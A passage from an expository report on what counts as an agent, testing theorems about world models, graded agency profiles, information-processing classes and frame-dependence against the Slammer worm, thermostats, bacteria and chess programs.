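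- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it acts.
- The memory holds as little as possible while still allowing optimal decisions.
- Y can present enough different problems. If two values of X lead to different probabilities for S, there must be some Y for which the best responses differ.

If two values of X give the same probabilities for S, the same responses are best for both, so a minimal memory won't distinguish them. If they give different probabilities, some later problem will require different responses, so the memory has to distinguish them. This proves that M preserves exactly the same differences as P(S | X), although it may encode them in another form. For example, a traveller who learns her destination only after leaving the library has to copy the whole map, but if she knew it beforehand, she could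 copy a single route.

Slammer's code is economical, but the worm meets none of the other conditions. A copy learns nothing after it starts, and it faces the same problem with every packet.

### Adapting to every change in the surroundings

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind tried to establish a firmer link between competence and models. The paper concerns agents that still do well after someone changes their environment. It starts from the same idea of agency as *Discovering Agents*.

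The agent makes a single decision, and an observer knows how the outcome is scored. The variables in the environment affect one another and the score, but the agent's decision affects only the score. Someone may change the environment by fixing a variable, altering its values by a rule, or hiding it from the agent. The agent learns either which change was made or the probability of each possible change. Its regret, δ, is the largest gap, across all these cases, between its expected score and the best possible one.

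For almost all such tasks, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. The model specifies which variables affect which and with what probabilities. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and is zero when the agent is optimal. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable has no effect on the average score.

The idea of the proof is to look for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates it with a choice between two treatments, and one can add numbers. Suppose treatment A cures patients who have an infection and treatment B cures the rest. A doctor can't see who is infected, and an observer wants to know q, the share of infected patients on a ward where everyone has taken a certain drug. The observer draws a patient from that ward with probability α and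 otherwise from a ward with no infections. The advantage of A over B is

α(2q − 1) − (1 − α)

which is zero when q = 1/(2α). If an optimal doctor switches from B to A when α passes 0.625, then q is 0.8. If she never switches, q is at most one half, and the observer can use a ward where everyone is infected instead. The observer then repeats the procedure for other variables and other changes. If q differs between a ward where everyone takes the drug and one where nobody does, for example, the drug affects infection.

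Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and measured how the errors in the recovered model varied with the agent's regret.

### Pursuing many goals

In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes them fully. The agent can get from any state to any other and always has at least two actions to choose from. The probability that an action in one state leads to another state doesn't change over time. The agent receives a goal, such as visiting certain states in order, and its policy assigns an action to each combination of goal and history. Some goals offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may be told to either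 repair a machine or find an engineer.

Let n be the largest number of steps, or sub-goals, that a goal may contain. For every goal up to that length, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. If P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state, then the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

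When P = 0.5 and an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 101 steps. Reducing that limit to 0.01 takes 10,001 steps. Even an agent that succeeds only one percent as often as the best possible one reveals P to within 0.1 if it maintains that rate for goals of up to 5,001 steps. But the bound is of little use for very rare events, because an error that is small in absolute terms can still be many times P.

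To recover P, an observer offers the agent what amounts to a series of bets. The agent must return to a certain state and take a certain action n times. It can succeed either by getting a particular result at most r times or by getting it more than r times. An optimal agent pursues whichever is more likely. If P is 0.3 and n is 100, it will aim for "more than r" while r is below 30, and for "at most r" from then on. The observer estimates P by raising r until the policy switches. A suboptimal agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

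Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, though the model an observer can recover from a randomised agent is less accurate.

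Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. When n is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove separately that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 60 and 50 percent of the time or 90 and 10 percent.

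### Why the theorems don't apply to Slammer

Slammer has one fixed goal, if it has any, and no input through which anyone could give it another. It therefore can't show the competence at many goals that the 2025 theorem requires. The network also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, because none of Slammer's packets can turn an infected machine back into a clean one.

The 2024 theorem doesn't apply to Slammer, but the reason depends on what one counts as Slammer's options, as its goal-directedness scores did. If the options are sending a packet and staying silent, sending is always best, wherever the vulnerable machines are. Richens and Everitt exclude such tasks because an agent can do well in them without knowing anything about its environment. If the options are addresses, the best choice changes when administrators repair some machines and not others, but Slammer doesn't adjust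 its choices. If only one vulnerable machine remained, an optimal agent that knew which machines had been repaired would send its packet straight there, while each packet from a copy of Slammer would have about one chance in 4.3 billion of reaching it.

This doesn't prove that Slammer lacks a model, since the theorems establish only what follows from competence. A system with an accurate model could still perform badly if it planned badly. Slammer's code is better evidence that it has no model, because the code is short enough to read in full and contains nothing that predicts an outcome.

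Even where the theorems apply, they don't show that an agent uses its model. Levine points out that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether the model is represented inside the agent. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing a good action for every goal and history would satisfy their theorem, even though the machine reading it would only look up rows, as Block's conversation machine does. The table would contain far more information than Slammer's code, but neither the machine nor Slammer would use its information to predict and compare the results of actions.

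### Robots and bacteria without models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again when it needs to has less need for an internal copy, which may be out of date. His group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices collecting empty drinks cans without a central map or plan. One part of the controller drove it up to a can but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm began to move when its own controller detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers.

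Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This need not contradict Brooks, because the theorem applies to agents that succeed at many goals, and his robot Herbert was built for one task. Brooks also objected to explicit representations, whereas the theorem allows the model to be implicit in the policy. A robot of Brooks's type that became good at thousands of long tasks would satisfy the theorem without a central map.

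Bacteria are a harder case because many people regard them as agents. In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth says that biologists describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and using it to make decisions. Yet the same biologists build simple dynamical models when they describe the cell mathematically.

A swimming *E. coli* keeps a chemical trace of the attractant concentrations it met over the last few seconds, and it turns less often if the present concentration is higher. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly moved bacteria of a related species into a solution with a higher but uniform concentration of an attractant. For a while the cells swam smoothly, as if they were climbing a gradient. The trace records only past concentrations, and nothing in the cell seems to predict what would happen if it turned. Swimming on is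 usually a good response because concentrations in nature tend to change gradually. The cell's policy fits that fact much as Slammer's packet fits the flaw it exploits, although the cell also responds to new measurements.

If a world model must predict the results of actions, neither Herbert nor the bacterium has one. A definition of agency that required such a model would exclude both, although Herbert could find its way around a cluttered office. The definition would still include the bandit program, which chooses its actions using four stored numbers that encode how its surroundings respond to each one. Requiring predictions over several steps, as in chess, would exclude the program, but the definition would then identify planners rather than agents in the minimal sense.

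Counting Herbert and the bacterium as having models would require a much weaker meaning of "model", such as an internal organization that suits the system's surroundings and helps it succeed. Slammer's code has that too. Requiring the system to keep responding to new information would exclude the worm but include a thermostat, and the word "model" would add nothing to the requirement of feedback. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that many artificial systems do their tasks with apparently no model. They preserve Conant and Ashby's intuition by asking how an observer can interpret an agent that succeeds at regulation. A model attributed in this way may be useful to the observer even if the agent doesn't consult it.

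Requiring observed semantic information instead of a model would separate the bacterium from Slammer, because only the bacterium acquires information it needs to survive. But this condition covers only information that helps a system persist, so it would exclude the chess program, which has the clearest world model of all the cases. The program uses its model to win games, and winning doesn't help keep it running.

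## Combining the conditions

Each condition so far gives an answer that many people would reject in at least one case, so a definition that combines several might do better. A chess program, for example, has a world model but does nothing to keep itself running, and a bacterium may have no world model even though it keeps itself alive. The table applies the conditions to the main cases. "Disputed" means the answer depends on how strictly one reads the condition or on what one counts as the system. "Unclear" appears once, for a worm that adapts how it spreads, because such a worm may or may not also repair itself.

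| Case | Persistence | Self-maintenance | Robustness | Explanation by goals | Adaptivity | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Xerox worm | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Language-model worm | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Flame | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
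| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Biological virus | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Chess program | No | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

On the conditions other than persistence, only the Xerox worm and the chess program have both a clear yes and a clear no. The Xerox worm restored its target size after losing segments, but it could not revise its method when the replacements kept crashing. It was robust against the disturbances its designers had foreseen, but adaptivity would have required it to handle one they had not foreseen. The chess program does well on the conditions about directing behaviour and badly on those about staying in existence.

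The biological virus has more disputed entries than any other case because "the virus" can mean the particle, the infected cell, or the lineage. A particle outside a cell only drifts. An infected cell repairs itself and responds to its surroundings, at least for a while. The lineage mutates, so selection can change how later viruses behave, which never happened to Slammer.

Explanation by goals is the only condition that clearly excludes Slammer and the flame and clearly includes the bacterium and the chess program. Three other cases in its column are still disputed.

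### Strict lists

The simplest way to combine conditions is to require all of them. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, does this in a theory meant mainly for AI assistants that decide for themselves when to step in. An agent must have five elements:

- standing intent, meaning commitments that last even while the system isn't acting on them;
- situated perception, which supplies evidence about the surroundings and the system's own condition;
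- significance appraisal, which weighs what matters in the present situation in light of those commitments;
- constrained selection, which chooses among permitted behaviours, including waiting;
- feedback with revision, which updates the system in light of what followed.

If any element is missing, the system is not an agent, however capable it is. A thermostat does not qualify because its threshold is fixed, it appraises nothing and its response is wired in. Ferreira calls it a "delegated system" because the person who sets the temperature gives it a task and can cancel that task at will. A system that is not an agent and has no such authorization is an "unmandated system". Slammer is one, because it lacks at least appraisal, selection and feedback, and its author kept no means of recalling it. Conficker is closer to a delegated system because its copies accepted updates from its authors.

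The list is less strict than it looks, because an element may be present only in part. A bacterium turns less often when the sugar concentration is rising. If that counts as a partial appraisal of what matters to the cell, the bacterium may qualify; otherwise it is classed with the thermostat. Ferreira also warns against treating agency as a sum of components. A system could have memory, planning and goals and still fail to organize its behaviour around them.

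Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, use a shorter and more demanding list. An agent must be able to represent its surroundings in a world model, work out from that model what each available action would probably lead to, and dependably carry out the one with the highest expected utility. For an action i with possible outcomes j, the expected utility is

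E(i) = Σ p(i, j) · U(i, j)

where the sum runs over the outcomes, p is the probability of each and U is its value to the agent. Suppose someone deciding whether to walk to work values the exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10, and the chance of rain is 0.8. Walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. She should take the bus if that comes to more than −3.

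Adlam and colleagues argue that no purely quantum system can compare possible actions, because this requires a separate copy of the system's model of the world for each action, and quantum mechanics does not allow a system to copy an unknown state perfectly. A chess program makes such copies whenever it works out the positions that different moves would lead to. The Slammer worm copied itself thousands of times a second but never made a copy to compare options.

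The chess program meets all the conditions on this list, but the thermostat, the Xerox worm and probably the bacterium don't. Adlam and colleagues accept that result because they are interested in the kind of agency people show when they deliberate, and they don't claim that it is the only kind. They also consider a system that looks up the best action in a table. In a complex environment, they argue, the table would need an entry for every variation in weather, bus times and goals, so a realistic agent has to model its surroundings instead. This argument rests on limited resources, so it doesn't apply to a small world where someone could write the table. They concede that outside quantum physics the difference between looking up an answer and modelling the world is a matter of degree, so even their strict list includes a condition without a sharp boundary.

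A strict list of conditions can exclude a system even when no single condition excludes it for the right reason. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* requires both adaptivity and the ability to represent how actions relate to outcomes. The self-tuning telephone filter passes the causal test for adaptivity, but it arguably fails the second requirement because it stores only a weight and a recent measurement. The bandit program has a better claim to meeting that requirement, because its four stored numbers record each arm's past rewards.

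However, a definition that requires several conditions wrongly excludes everything that any one of them wrongly excludes. If a definition required all six conditions in the table, the chess program would fail two of them. Only the bacterium and the language-model worm could pass, and only if they met the conditions for which their entries are uncertain. Adding conditions to keep worms out may therefore leave a worm as one of the last two candidates.

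### Graded profiles

A strict list of conditions also puts everything that fails it into one class, so it doesn't distinguish Slammer from a thermostat or a boulder. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the single verdict with a profile of five dimensions. Dung doesn't discuss worms, so the last column of this table is this report's application of the account to them.

| Dimension | What it measures | Slammer |
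|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming for certain states in many situations and maintaining them despite disturbance | None for a copy, disputed for the population |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without anyone's prompting and, at higher levels, relying on learning | Low, since each copy runs unprompted but never learns |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world in pursuit of goals without a person's help | Apparently high |
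| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time, with a learned sense of what is useful for later goals | None |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, which involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on them | None |

On this profile, Slammer seems to score higher than a chess program in two respects. It needed no prompting, while the chess program waits for its opponent, and it disrupted flights, while the chess program affects only a game. Dung counts one system as having more agency overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The chess program is more goal-directed, so neither would have more agency overall.

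Dung avoids this result by treating goal-directedness as a threshold. A robot that moved entirely at random could act without help and change its surroundings, but those effects would serve no systematic purpose. Dung therefore holds that a system with no goal-directedness scores zero on the other dimensions too, and isn't an agent. A copy of Slammer closely resembles the random robot, because the addresses it targeted had nothing to do with where the vulnerable machines were. If the copy has no goal, its apparent autonomy and efficacy don't count toward agency.

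So the graded account still contains a yes-or-no question, which decides whether the worm is an agent. Dung's answer requires that the goal be a state the system seeks in many situations, and that ascribing it help people predict, understand or control the system. Slammer's population meets the first condition, at least on a loose reading, but the mechanical description predicts its behavior better than a goal does. A profile is much more useful for systems above the threshold, where it can show that a bacterium has goals but doesn't plan, or that an unaided chatbot affects the world only through the people who read its text.

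A profile contains more information than a verdict, but people can still disagree about which dimensions it should include. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook surveys several disciplines and arrives at eight: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity, structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. Efficacy, on which Slammer seemed to do best, is not among them. Self-maintenance appears only as part of embodiment, so a system could do badly at it and still have a respectable profile. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a definition by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that includes efficacy and adds generality, the ability to act in many domains. Slammer has no generality.

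### Classes of information processing

Profiles and lists mostly describe what systems do, and systems that work in different ways can do the same things. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose looking at how a system transforms its input. Let I be the input, R the output and ε random noise. A Class I system has no memory and at most makes the input larger or smaller:

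R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

The factor α may drift over time, but it doesn't depend on the input. A Class II system can have a memory and change its input in more complicated ways, but the transformation T stays fixed:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes according to a rule G, which takes account of the system's own output:

R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + ε(t)

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t))

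Kagan and colleagues simulated one example of each class. The Class I example was a switch. The Class II example was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has already received. The Class III example was a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity in response to its recent activity. When they applied a regular wave and plotted current against voltage, the plain memristor traced the same loop on every cycle, while the self-adjusting memristor's loop gradually shifted.

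They claim that agency requires Class III processing, but say explicitly that it is not enough. The telephone filter probably belongs to Class III, since its weight changes with its output, but that does not commit them to calling it an agent. Slammer fails the requirement because its rule never changes. A chess program that doesn't learn also fails, which is a serious problem for anyone who considers such a program a clear case of agency.

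The classification is harder to apply than it looks from the equations. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. The switch in their simulation also changes state on a fixed schedule, regardless of its input, whereas a thermostat responds to the room's temperature.

A deeper problem is that the line between Class II and Class III depends on what one counts as the rule. A plain memristor's resistance changes, but Kagan and colleagues place it in Class II because the law governing that change stays the same. One could say that the self-adjusting memristor also follows a fixed law, though a larger one, if its sensitivity is counted as part of its internal state.

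### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* generalizes this kind of dependence. It starts from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, lists adaptivity separately, and argues that each of the four resulting properties depends on a choice that the system itself does not determine.

The first property is individuality. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, a learning program's boundary could include the whole neural network that processes its observations or only the last few layers. Moving the boundary can change which policy is optimal.

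An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. But the results of formal methods for finding the source, such as Kenton and colleagues' causal test, depend on which variables the modeller includes.

Goals depend on a frame because a goal can be devised to fit any behaviour, as the goals tailored to Slammer's packets were. A rock can be described as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and a further principle is needed to dismiss that goal as meaningless. Adaptivity depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptive. If agency requires all four properties, and each depends on a frame, then agency also depends on a frame.

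The argument establishes less than its conclusion suggests. Its claim about the source of action is only that some cases have different results under two plausible choices, and its claim about adaptivity covers many systems, not all. The argument also includes the claim that the choices are arbitrary, but it leaves open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If some are better than others, the choice is not entirely arbitrary.

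Which of the four properties Slammer has depends on the frame. In one frame, the system is a single copy, its goal is to send exactly the packets it sends, and any effect of input on output counts as adaptivity. The copy's one reading of the timer changes all its later addresses, so it has all four properties. A stricter frame requires that a goal predict the copy's behaviour better than its mechanism does, and that the behaviour respond to its own results. Under those requirements, the copy lacks two of the four properties.

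Attributing the dispute about worms to a difference in frames does not resolve it. Under the permissive frame, a wind-up clock also counts as an agent, because the position in which someone sets the hands affects every later position. People who reject that result need a reason to prefer the stricter frame, and finding one is the original problem restated. Frame-dependence is more helpful with individual entries in the table. For example, the dispute over whether the Xerox worm maintained itself largely disappears once both sides say whether its processors are part of it.

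The example of velocity suggests that a property can depend on the frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and both are objective facts. This counts against the objection by Kagan and colleagues that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of an objective feature of a system. But the comparison is limited, because physicists have exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another. Nobody has yet supplied such rules for agency, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves even a precise definition of a frame to later work.

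*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) describes an infinite regress that arises if an outside agent has to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings, because that agent would need another agent to draw its own boundary. One way to avoid the regress is to find boundaries without an observer. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) proposes that an entity is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Living things fit this definition because partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones. Soap bubbles also fit, but Biehl does not consider them agents because agents must also act, perceive and pursue goals.

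Under this proposal, a copy of Slammer probably counts as an entity, because most of its code would rarely appear without the rest. The population of copies may count too, since one infected host makes others more likely. The proposal therefore leaves open which of the two to call "the worm".

### Monster-barring

Anyone who strengthens a definition after meeting Slammer invites the charge that the new condition is ad hoc, meaning that its only purpose is to remove an awkward case. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of this manoeuvre in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue about Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

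V − E + F = 2

Here V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8, 12 and 6, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One pupil then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil replies that this is a monster, not a true polyhedron, and changes the definition to exclude it. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". It protects the formula from each new counterexample but does not explain why the formula holds for the remaining solids.

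The dialogue also contains a better response, which is to find the step in the proof that fails for the counterexample. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. That can't be done with the hollow cube, because its surface is in two separate pieces. Requiring that the surface can be stretched flat in this way excludes the hollow cube on the basis of what the proof needs. It also excludes a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the sum is 0.

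Defining an agent as something that "keeps itself or its copies going and is not a computer worm" is monster-barring, that is, changing a definition only to exclude a counterexample. The added clause excludes Slammer but not flames. Requiring a system to vary its means when it fails excludes flames and James's iron filings as well as the worm, and includes his frog. It also lets an observer predict what the system will do when someone puts an obstacle in its way. Neither this requirement nor Kenton and colleagues' causal test was originally devised to deal with worms, and the causal test also distinguishes between two mice that behave identically until the cheese gives them a shock.

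Dung offers more general standards for judging an account of agency. It should fit established usage, give definite answers in most cases, convey how systems differ, and explain things that notions such as intelligence or sentience don't already explain. It should also leave open, as far as possible, what agents are made of and how they came about. A condition that simply excludes worms conveys almost nothing about how systems differ. A requirement that agents be alive is more informative, but Dung thinks a definition should not rule out artificial agents in advance. Jaeger could answer that his requirement doesn't exclude machines arbitrarily, because he explains what organisms do that machines don't.

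People can adopt a condition for a bad reason even if it has a good independent purpose. Someone might adopt self-maintenance because it excludes Slammer and ignore that it also excludes the chess program. This danger grows when people combine conditions freely. The eight cases in the table can be classified as agents or non-agents in 256 ways. If every entry were settled and no two rows were alike, combining the six conditions with "and", "or" and "not" could produce any of these classifications, including absurd ones. Fitting all eight cases is therefore only weak evidence that a combination is correct. The combination has to be tested on a case that wasn't used to choose it, as adaptivity was tested on the telephone filter.
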